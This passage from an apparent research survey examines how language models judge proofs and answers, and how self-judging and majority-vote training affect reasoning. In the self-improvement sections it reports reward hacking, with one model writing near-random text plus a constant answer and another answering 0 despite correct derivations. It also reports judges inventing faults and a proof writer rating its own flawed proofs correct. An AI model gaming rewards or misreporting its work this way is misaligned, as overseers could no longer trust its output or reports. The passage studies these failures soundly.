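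DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts', partly because its errors offset each other. It passed 39.6% of bad proofs and failed 12.3% of good ones. The model judges were most lenient in combinatorics, where proofs often need a new construction. Several were too harsh in complex analysis, probably because they demanded routine steps that experts allow proofs to omit.

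Asking GPT-5.2 Pro to penalize advanced theorems used without proof hardly changed its agreement with the experts. The experts had graded by a looser standard, so following the instruction might have lowered that agreement. The small change suggests that the model largely did not follow the instruction.

### What prompting recovered in small judges

Prompts mattered much more in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters. The judges had to decide without a reference solution whether an olympiad proof was completely correct. Averaged over three datasets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting.

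The small judges differed more from the large models in self-consistency, the share of proofs on which a judge gives the same verdict three times in a row. Their self-consistency was up to about 25% lower. They also accepted more flawed proofs, but rejected correct ones about as often as the large models did. They sometimes repeated a proof's bad reasoning and approved it, or made up the argument it was missing.

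Naik and colleagues then used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would make gpt-oss-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With twelve prompts combined, the model found nearly all the errors, but with the best single prompt it found only 108. One of the twelve used the habit of filling gaps by asking the model to repair the proof, and any proof that needed repair was counted as wrong.

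This does not show that the small model could judge nearly all of the proofs correctly, because some of the prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. If twelve prompts each independently rejected 20% of correct proofs, 93% of correct proofs would be rejected by at least one prompt. The researchers therefore searched again for a more balanced set of prompts. The resulting procedure uses twelve calls to the model and accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are favorable.

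The second set raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the large models, and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. We would expect part of the gain in consistency from combining twelve verdicts. The accuracy gain is more interesting because the researchers had tuned the prompts on a different model. It suggests the small judges could recognize many of the errors they had been accepting.

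*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), however, tried three cheap judges, including gpt-oss-120B, and rejected them because they were too inaccurate or favored proofs by particular models. The paper's purpose was to compare several models, so this bias mattered more there than it would for filtering one model's proofs.

### Planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues controlled the errors by inserting them into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each fault, such as an unjustified lemma or imprecise notation, matched a deduction in the marking scheme. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

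They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (total squared difference between paired grades / total expected if the grades were paired at random)

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Agreement between the experts was 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 without a reference solution, and none reached 0.70 even with the solution and marking scheme. The models' scores are poor, but they measure more than error detection, because a judge may find a fault and still deduct four points where the scheme deducts two. The small number of problems also makes the exact figures uncertain.

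Training on synthetic examples of planted errors helped mainly when the judge had the reference solution and marking scheme. With them, kappa for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.02 to 0.35, compared with a rise from 0.06 to 0.07 without them. The model apparently learned to compare a solution with a correct one, but not to find errors without one.

### Reading the steps or solving the problem

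Ospanov and colleagues say the judges' scores are low without a reference because the judge must first derive a correct solution. This is the solving account applied to proofs. Their results support it only weakly, because providing the solution and marking scheme raised agreement by an average of 0.06. An answer key helped far more in the MATH experiment described earlier. A reference proof, like a correct program, helps a judge less than an answer key does, because a valid proof may take another route. Some of the smaller judges did worse with the reference.

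*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* provides the best evidence that models can judge single steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple logical language that a program can check. They took one invalid step from each logically flawed proof by nine leading models, then asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps. For example, GPT-5.2 had derived B from "A or B" in a proof, but when given the step alone, it pointed out that A could be true and B false. A judge that always says no would also have rejected every step, but these models gave valid counterexamples.

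Checking whole proofs was harder. Arkoudas and Batzoglou used 300 proofs, 53 of them with a planted error, so calling every proof correct would score 82%. Models got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if they located the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.2 only 84%. Unlike judges of olympiad proofs, most models erred mainly by rejecting correct proofs, as GPT-4 did with graph colorings.

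OpenAI's o3, one of the older models, judged proofs much better than it wrote them. It wrote acceptable proofs for 22% of problems, but on a largely identical set it gave the right verdict on 75% of flawed proofs and about 90% of correct ones. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Models wrote acceptable proofs about pairs of programs in 56.4% of tasks, while their verdicts on single claims closely matched an automatic solver's.

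Formal proofs are well suited to checking one step at a time, because each step lists exactly what it relies on. Proofs in ordinary language leave routine facts unstated, and a line that looks unsupported may be justified by the structure of the whole proof. This may be why the strictest step-by-step prompt in Naik and colleagues' study made judges reject many more correct proofs, lowering GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27%.

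Overall, the evidence suggests that judges find false steps by checking the proof locally. Finding omissions probably depends more on the ability to solve the problem, because a judge has to know what a complete proof would contain. Pandit and colleagues also observe that their judges ranked roughly in order of problem-solving ability, and suggest that some minimum level of this ability may be necessary. But a better solver can also supply the missing argument itself, so it will not necessarily notice more gaps.

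### When a program checks the proof

Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The writer must first formalize the proof, translating both the claim and the argument into Lean's language. Lean would reject the false step about 4 and 6. It would also reject the proof that covers only half of the odd numbers, because the other half would remain as an unproved goal. Omissions are therefore no harder for Lean to detect than false statements.

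A judge still has to decide whether the formal claim means the same as the original. If a translation required n to be both odd and even, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. *Magenta* (2026), a system that combines a language model with Lean, uses a separate judge for this comparison, on the assumption that confirming a match is easier than writing the formal claim.

In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), 8% to 12% of the statements with proofs that Lean accepted did not match the original problem. On the hard AIME competition problems, the share ranged from 25% to 88%, though few proofs succeeded. The share was probably higher there because mistranslation sometimes makes a problem easy enough for the model to prove.

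Language models can catch many of these mismatches, but much less reliably than Lean. The judge in *ProofPatch* (2026) judged 84.5% of formal statements correctly. Some of the human labels were also doubtful. Annotators marked two translations of a number theory exercise as faithful, although both included n = 0, for which the statement is false.

Translation can also cause a correct proof to be rejected. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. Of 137 proofs, 57 contained a wrong step, 24 were incomplete but otherwise correct, and 56 were fully correct. The system rarely missed the faults, but it reported an error in 11 of the fully correct proofs and called another 4 incomplete.

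## Self-improvement by self-judging, task by task

Using a model to filter its own answers leaves the model unchanged, but developers can also train it on the answers it accepts, so that it produces more like them. If the model judges its own work well enough, it can improve without answer keys, human graders or a stronger model to learn from.

### The loop and its conditions

Each round of self-improvement has three steps:

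1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model judges the answers, and a program keeps those it accepts.
3. The developers train the model on the accepted answers.

The trained model then begins the next round. Song and colleagues set out three conditions for a round to help. The answers must vary in quality, the verdicts must tend to favor the better ones, and the trained model must write about as well as the filtered answers. The last two conditions give a simple bound:

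rise in accuracy ≥ generation–verification gap − accuracy lost in training

If the gap is 4 points and the trained model falls 1 point short of the accepted answers, accuracy rises by 3 points. If the gap is zero, the accepted answers are no better than the model's usual ones, and any improvement must come from something other than judging.

An earlier approach had a model review and revise its answer without any training. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that, without outside feedback, this usually failed to improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Some earlier successes had relied on the true answers to decide when to stop revising. Revision is riskier than filtering because one wrong verdict can lead the model to replace a correct answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) then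 trained a model using its own grades. The model wrote several responses to an instruction, graded them, and learned to prefer those with higher grades.

### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues ran the self-improvement loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, which reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict. The gaps started at 1.8 to 4.1 points and fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in large models as in small ones. On MATH the gaps took four rounds to shrink this far, and the models still got most problems wrong at that point.

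The gap between judging and generating can close while a model still makes many errors. Suppose that out of 100 answers, a model gives 50 correct ones that it would accept, 30 wrong ones that it would reject, and 20 wrong ones that it would accept. Filtering leaves 70 answers, of which 50, or 71%, are correct. If training reproduces this mix of answers exactly, the model is then right 71% of the time, but it accepts all of its remaining wrong answers, so a second round of filtering removes nothing.

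The 7-billion-parameter model started with a larger gap, 7.2 points, when it judged without reasoning first. That gap almost disappeared after one round. Verdicts without reasoning pushed accuracy on individual questions toward 0% or 100%, while verdicts with reasoning raised it slightly on most questions.

In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than their measured gap. Song and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the answer format. Strict scoring counts a correct number only if it appears in the required form, and the models had lost points by giving correct numbers outside that form. After one round, strict and lenient scoring gave the same results. If the experiment had reported only accuracy before and after training, readers would have credited the extra gain to judging.

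The loop also made the answers less varied. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of k answers to a question was correct, for k up to 128. This rate rose over the rounds when k was small but fell when k was large. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts. Then 128 attempts almost always include a correct answer. If the judge keeps rejecting that answer and training reduces its share to 0.1%, 128 attempts will include it only 12% of the time. This loss may not show in average accuracy, because the model has become more consistent on easier questions.

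Filtering with the true answers prevented the loss of variety, but filtering the 7-billion-parameter model's answers with a 72-billion-parameter judge did not, because the judge also accepted some wrong answers and training then concentrated on those. A stronger judge may therefore raise accuracy further without preserving the rare correct answers that later rounds need.

### Sharpening

A model can improve by learning only from its own output, even though it gets no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that this is possible because models already contain better answers than they usually give. They use *sharpening* to mean any process that shifts a model toward the answers it is most certain of. The simplest measure of certainty is the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer.

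A model can easily miss its own most probable answer. Suppose it begins a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses equally among five continuations, so each complete solution using A has a 12% probability. After B, it picks the same continuation 90% of the time, so that solution has a 36% probability. Choosing the likeliest option at each step leads to A and misses the likeliest complete solution. Finding that solution can require an enormous search, but calculating the probability of a given solution is easy.

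The cost account describes this kind of asymmetry, except that here the easy check measures the probability the model assigns to an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Sharpening therefore helps only where the answers the model assigns higher probability are also more likely to be correct.

Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. The kept answers were more accurate than single random answers for every combination of model and task. Compared with choosing the most likely option at each step, the method helped at least one model on every task but made some models worse. With GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on GSM8K, it selected short answers, because each additional word lowers an answer's total probability, and these answers left out intermediate steps that the model needed.

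Training on the most probable answers raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and task that the researchers tried. The relative gains over step-by-step choice were 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, 12% for the same model on a set of logic questions, 9% for Mistral 7B on MATH, and 2% for Phi-3.5-Mini on GSM8K. These figures probably overstate the typical gain, because the researchers picked combinations in which selection already worked well and reported the best point in each training run.

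### How much improvement a gap can support

One round's gap does not necessarily limit the total improvement, because training can also make the model a better judge. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with two rates. The "solver" is the model giving one answer, and the "verifier" is the same model selecting among several. They assume that the remaining gap drives both to improve, the solver at rate α and the verifier at a slower rate β. The gap then shrinks by a constant proportion in each period until it reaches a final value, and:

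solver's total improvement = (starting gap − final gap) × α / (α − β)

If the verifier never improves, β is zero and the solver improves by as much as the gap closes. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver improves by twice that amount.

The curves fitted ten rounds of training well, but this only weakly supports the explanation, since many processes that slow down over time would fit similar curves. The researchers also measured improvement as falling uncertainty, meaning that the model gave higher probabilities to its own answers, but a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Accuracy did rise in these experiments, from 30% to 45% on MATH for Phi-4-mini and from 63% to 89% on GSM8K for Llama 3.2 3B, though the models were tested on the same questions they had trained on.

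### Rewarding the most common answer

Many recent methods draw several answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward every answer that matches it, instead of asking the model to judge each answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 32 answers per question. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way roughly doubled its accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the true answers.

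On a single question, such training can only strengthen the answer that was already most common. If an answer starts with a 40% share and each round triples its odds, its share rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%, whether or not it is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved a general version of this result. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Training changed whether the model's answer was correct on only three.

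Training on many questions together can also correct some wrong majority answers. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on majority answers and tested it on 134 hard problems held out from training. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. Afterwards, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh samples from the same model would produce by chance.

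Their explanation is that the model learns from hundreds of questions at once, and the correct votes tend to push its parameters in a shared direction, while the wrong votes push in unrelated directions and largely cancel. To test this, they compared the direction of training under altered labels with the direction under true ones, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the figure at about 1, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced it to 0.29. A judge with a consistent bias could therefore harm training much more than one that makes more frequent but unrelated mistakes.

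Training on true answers still worked better than training on majority answers. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, true answers raised single-answer accuracy by 26 points and majority answers raised it by 24. The gap was larger for the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers, which rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true answers but only to 77.2% with majority answers. Most of the benefit of majority training came from making single answers agree with the vote, as the sharpening account predicts.

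Longer training often undoes the gains. On Shafayat and colleagues' third training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the full reward because all its answers agreed. In work by He and colleagues, such a collapse still came after about 1,000 steps, even with training settings adjusted to delay it. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made responses too short, and rewarding average confidence per word made them repetitive.

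*Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes votes on reworded versions of each question. With this change, the accuracy of the votes stayed stable in three Qwen models, but it fell sharply under ordinary majority training. Even with rewording, a model could still earn rewards by giving the same answer to every question, because that answer would always match the majority. Preliminary evidence from He and colleagues suggests that rewards from self-verification avoid the collapse.

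### Learning from other models

In Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, three small models from different developers answer each question in turn. Each sees the earlier answers, and the last model's answer serves as the reference. For each earlier model, a program calculates how much its own answer helps it predict the reference:

r = ln(probability of the reference given the question and the model's answer / probability given the question alone)

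The model then trains on its own answer with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(r/3)). If its answer makes the reference 20 times as likely, r is about 3 and the weight is 0.27. If its answer makes no difference, the weight is 0.5. The last model trains on the reference itself, and the order changes between passes through the data.

The table compares the average gain with that from training each model on majority answers, calculated from the accuracies that Feng and colleagues report.

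| Benchmark | Peer-predictive training | Majority answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | +3.0 points | +0.1 |
| MATH-500, problems with whole-number answers | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | +4.3 | +1.2 |

The method beat majority training in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, so agreement alone does not explain the gains. But the gains are modest, and some are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The models also trained on the test questions, without their answers, so the results do not show how much they would improve on new questions.

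The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Feng and colleagues argue that larger updates correct the answers that contribute least to the reference. But as they describe the procedure, each update makes a model more likely to repeat its own answer, so larger updates should reinforce those unhelpful answers. The gains may come from practice at reading other models' solutions, or from the turns in which a model trains on the reference.

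### Outside mathematics

Song and colleagues found a near-zero generation-verification gap on trivia, so the loop can gain almost nothing on factual questions. Sharpening also doesn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because it can only select from answers the model already produces.

On puzzles, the starting model matters more. The largest Qwen-2 model had a 17-point gap on small Sudoku grids, while smaller models had no gap. A gap that large would give a first round of training plenty to learn from. Choosing the most probable answer also helped a Llama 2 model that had been trained on the Game of 24. Neither result shows what repeated rounds of training would do.

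*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that was trained on science questions and rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. After 846 steps, it worked out that a sucrose solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its attempts gave 0 and so earned the full reward, which taught the model not to report results it could still work out.

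The self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues improved over three rounds, both at following instructions and at judging responses. GPT-4 did much of the grading behind this result, and the responses also grew longer. If GPT-4 and the self-rewarding model both favored longer responses, that preference could account for part of the measured gain. In mathematics, checking final answers limits the effect of such preferences, at least on the measurement, but open-ended instructions have no single correct answer to check against.

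The danger is greater in creative writing. If a model picks stories for its own training partly for their polished sentences, each round of training will push it a little further toward polish, even after readers have stopped caring about more of it. The grades it gives its stories would keep rising, so developers would need new judgments from readers after every round to notice the problem.

### Does the gap predict the gain?

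If training is faithful, a positive gap should lead to a gain over a single round, but the size of the gain is harder to predict. Sun and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing some of the answers a model had selected for its own training with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The first column of figures shows the change in the selected answers' initial accuracy. The second shows the model's final accuracy relative to ordinary self-improvement, averaged over three schedules for introducing the new answers.

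| Model and task | Selected answers at the start | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | +5.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | +1.0 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | −1.6 | −0.8 |

In all four cases, results rose or fell with the quality of the training answers. But the largest improvement in the answers produced only about a third of the gain that Llama got on MATH from a much smaller improvement. Four cases, some with differences of about a point, are not enough to establish a reliable rule.

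A shrinking gap is not a reliable sign of progress either. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell by 40% on SimulEq and 26% on MultiArith, but accuracy rose more on MultiArith. A gap can shrink because the model has learned to avoid mistakes that the judge catches, or because the judge has started to accept those mistakes. Models already grade themselves generously. When Song and colleagues had them grade their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common grade was 10.

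The starting gap does not predict when a long training run will begin to do harm. Shafayat and colleagues observed that the model's reward jumped just as its accuracy collapsed, so the reward could not serve as a warning. They could detect the collapse by tracking accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers, and stopping training when that accuracy peaked preserved the gains. They suggest using the time a model takes to collapse as a quick measure of how well its confidence tracks correctness, and hence of how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with known answers.

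A proper test would measure the gap for many combinations of model and task, then train each model on answers selected by its own judgments, including where there was no gap. Researchers would also train copies of each model on randomly chosen answers of its own and on its majority answers. If random answers produced the same gain, the model had probably learned the format. If majority answers produced the same gain, the model's judgments had added nothing beyond counting which answer was most common.

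## How training on reasoning changes judging

In the self-improvement loop, a model learns from its own verdicts. Developers of reasoning models mostly use a more reliable signal, such as known answers to mathematics problems or tests for a program. This training has made models much better at solving problems, but it rewards judging only indirectly.

### What the reward reaches

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares their final answers with the correct one. A solution earns 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it does not. GRPO, a widely used method, then scores each solution against the others for the same problem:

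advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

Rewarding correct final answers can also reinforce checks that the model writes in the middle of a solution. If a check corrects a mistake in a sum and leads to the right answer, training makes that kind of check more likely. But training reinforces a pointless check in a correct solution just as much. It also doesn't reward the model for identifying a wrong final answer after giving it, because the task doesn't require a verdict.

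Models from 2024 such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 usually worked through a problem once and then answered. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made long reasoning with frequent checks common. By late 2026, the best models judged plans, short programs and mathematical reasoning much better than the models of 2024 had. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning, because the newer models also differ in size and data, and their developers may have trained them to judge.

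### Qwen models before and after training

Lu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training on reasoning. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families with versions that the developer had trained further, partly with GRPO. This post-training raised average accuracy at solving problems by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. In both families, it made models reject fewer of their own correct answers but accept more of their own wrong ones. Their verifier gain fell when they judged themselves but rose when they judged models from other families, especially for Qwen3.

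Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain little from judging themselves because they already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

If this is right, a model can still judge as well as before when filtering its answers no longer improves accuracy, because it already uses that judgment while solving. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and its check accepts 45 of those and 15 of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to 75%. If training teaches the model to run the same check while solving, and to start again whenever an answer fails, 75% of its final answers will be correct without any filtering. Running the check again then removes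 nothing, because every answer has already passed it.

Such a model should still be useful for judging other models' answers, which it has not already checked. The larger gain on other model families fits this prediction.

Qwen2.5 does not fit the explanation, because it hardly ever writes a checking phrase, yet post-training also lowered its gain from judging itself. Part of the fall may come from the models answering more questions correctly, which leaves fewer errors to remove. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a verifier gain of 19 points when 30% of the answers are correct, but 16 points when 65% are. This does not explain why the models accepted a larger share of their own errors. Better solvers may make subtler errors that any judge would find harder to catch. Because post-training changed both the answers and the judge, the comparison cannot separate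 a worse judge from answers that are harder to judge.

Counting phrases such as "But wait" is also a crude way to find checks, because a model can write them while merely agreeing with what it has already written. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined passages of this kind and found that when a sentence in them began with "But", the next word was "wait" 38% of the time.

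### Do unprompted checks change the answer?

Reasoning models often keep checking their work after they find an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems, and had another model mark every point where a candidate answer appeared. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models did more of this checking on easy problems than on hard ones.

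A check that confirms an answer can still be useful. If 80% of first answers are correct, even a perfect judge will confirm 80% of them. The share of wrong first answers that the model repairs is more informative. If 70% of first answers were correct, a gain of 3.5 points would mean that the model repaired, on net, about 12% of the wrong ones, which is still low.

These figures exclude checks that a model makes before it reaches its first answer, which are more common. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the role of each step in 1,260 solutions and arguments by five models. On average, reasoning models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per solution and whole answers 6.1 times. When a check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Models used 20% of the corrected steps to derive a correct final answer,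 compared with 5% of the originals.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A correction made halfway through a solution raises the accuracy of the first answer, so Kang and colleagues would count it as better solving. If judging now happens during generation, most of its benefit probably comes from these early checks. Labels of this kind can't prove that, though, because a model might have reached the right answer without the correction.

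Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, changed the numbers in individual reasoning steps to test how much each step affected the model's final answer. They measured the change in that answer's probability once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes. They called a step decorative if the average was at most half a percentage point. On MATH, about 35% of steps were decorative in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B.

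Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one test, Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and answered incorrectly. By changing the model's internal activations, they could make it use the check and recover the right answer in up to 51% of such cases.

When a model is already nearly certain of an answer, a sound check will hardly change the probability, because there is nothing to correct. "Decorative" is therefore too strong a word for many of these steps. The ignored checks are better evidence that models sometimes write out a check without using it.

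### Training a model only to judge

The experiments in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (ICML 2026) show more directly how each skill affects the other. The researchers trained one copy of each of three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. Both copies were trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps.

For the judging copies, a program compared the model's solutions with the answer key and labelled each one correct or wrong. The researchers dropped problems that the model never solved and used equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by always giving the same verdict. Training rewarded the judging copies only for correct verdicts, not for solving problems.

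The judging columns in the table show the change in accuracy at judging solutions written by a different model. Solving is an average over six benchmarks, and length is the average number of tokens per solution.

| Qwen2.5 model | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Length, trained to solve | Length, trained to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
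| 1.5 billion | +0.4 points | +16.7 points | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | −4.6 | +5.9 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | +4.4 | +5.0 | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained to judge solutions learned to solve problems as well as models trained to solve them. For the two smaller models, training on solving did not improve judging as much as training on judging did. But the 7-billion-parameter model learned to judge other models' solutions almost as well from solving as from judging, so the asymmetry may not hold for larger models.

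The models trained to solve were not hard to match on easier problems. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% on MATH-500 and 10.0% on the 2024 AIME before either kind of training. It scored 70.9% and 16.3% after training to solve, and 74.7% and 19.4% after training to judge. The two papers sampled answers differently, but training to solve seems to have helped only on the harder problems.

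These results count against the solving account. They also suggest that the two skills may be correlated across models partly because good judging produces good solving.

Another possible explanation for the improvement in solving is that the judging copies solved each problem before giving a verdict, so rewarding right verdicts also rewarded correct solving.

A further test makes it less likely that this is the full explanation. The researchers took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes much more often than the one trained to solve, which did only slightly better than the original model. The two trained models had similar overall accuracy at solving, so the difference in recovery probably comes from noticing mistakes.

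The shorter solutions are surprising because a model that checks its work more might be expected to write more. The researchers suggest that training to judge teaches models to check only when something looks wrong. Alternatively, training to solve may let solutions grow longer, provided they end with the right answer.

### Training one model to do both

In the same study, alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average accuracy for the smallest and largest models, 22.7% and 40.3%, compared with 20.2% and 38.9% for training only on solving. Mixing both rewards into every training step worked less well and lowered the largest model's accuracy to 37.2%.

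Pan and colleagues combine the skills more tightly. Their model writes a solution and a verdict on it in one response, which earns:

- 1 for a correct solution that the model calls correct
- 0.5 for a correct solution that it calls wrong
- 0.25 for a wrong solution that it calls wrong
- 0 for a wrong solution that it calls correct

This reward scheme favors accepting solutions. If the model thinks its solution has a probability q of being correct, its expected reward is q for calling it correct and 0.25 + 0.25q for calling it wrong. Calling it correct therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever q is above one-third. Early in training, the models called nearly every solution correct, and this earned them more reward as their solving improved. They learned to reject wrong solutions only after their progress at solving had slowed.

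The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks and, for comparison, the scores that two useless judges would get on the same answers.

| Qwen2.5 model | Verdicts right, trained only on answers | Accepting everything | Verdicts right, trained on both | Rejecting everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 26.8% | 24.0% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 3 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
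| 7 billion | 46.6% | 41.7% | 73.7% | 55.9% |

Models trained only on final answers scored barely better than a judge that accepts everything. Most of the smallest model's rise from 27% to 80% could come from learning to reject answers more often. On AIME, it solved 4.6% of problems and gave the right verdict 91.7% of the time, less than the 95.4% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. The largest model has the lowest score in the fourth column but the biggest lead over a judge that rejects everything, so it probably learned the most about telling right answers from wrong ones. All three models were also slightly better at solving problems when trained on both rewards than when trained on answers alone.

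Checking final answers doesn't help in judging most proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a judge on proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for giving grades close to the experts'.

A judge can earn this reward by guessing the grade and inventing the faults, much as GPT-4 rejected unfinished plans for made-up reasons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real, and made the judge's reward depend on the checker's findings too. By the checker's own scores, the average quality of the judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the judge's grading remained as accurate as before.

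Shao and colleagues then used the judge to train a model to write proofs. When they asked this model to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A worthless proof receives a reward of up to 0.24 if the model identifies its faults and nothing if the model rates it perfect. Unlike Pan and colleagues' scheme, this one doesn't reward an accurate verdict more when the proof is good. A model choosing between the grades 0 and 1 does best by picking the one to which it assigns the higher probability.

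In each round of training, the proof writer started as a copy of the newly trained judge, and the proofs it wrote that were harder to judge became training material for the next judge. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure that combined many verdicts on each proof replaced the human graders.

The final model both wrote and judged proofs, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 verdicts on each. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its attempt. These results are strong evidence that one model can learn both jobs well. They don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed, because the experiments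 include no proof writer trained without it.

Newer methods try to reduce the need for human labels. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model first judges an attempt while it can see the reference solution, which makes gaps easier to find. The model then learns to give the same feedback without the reference.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trains a model on its own answers, without any known correct answers. An internal judge filters out low-confidence answers. Removing the judge lowered accuracy from 13.5% to 8.5% on the 2025 AIME and from 13.7% to 11.6% on the 2024 contest. The researchers attribute the drop to training on common wrong answers, which are also a problem for majority voting.

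### Beyond checkable answers

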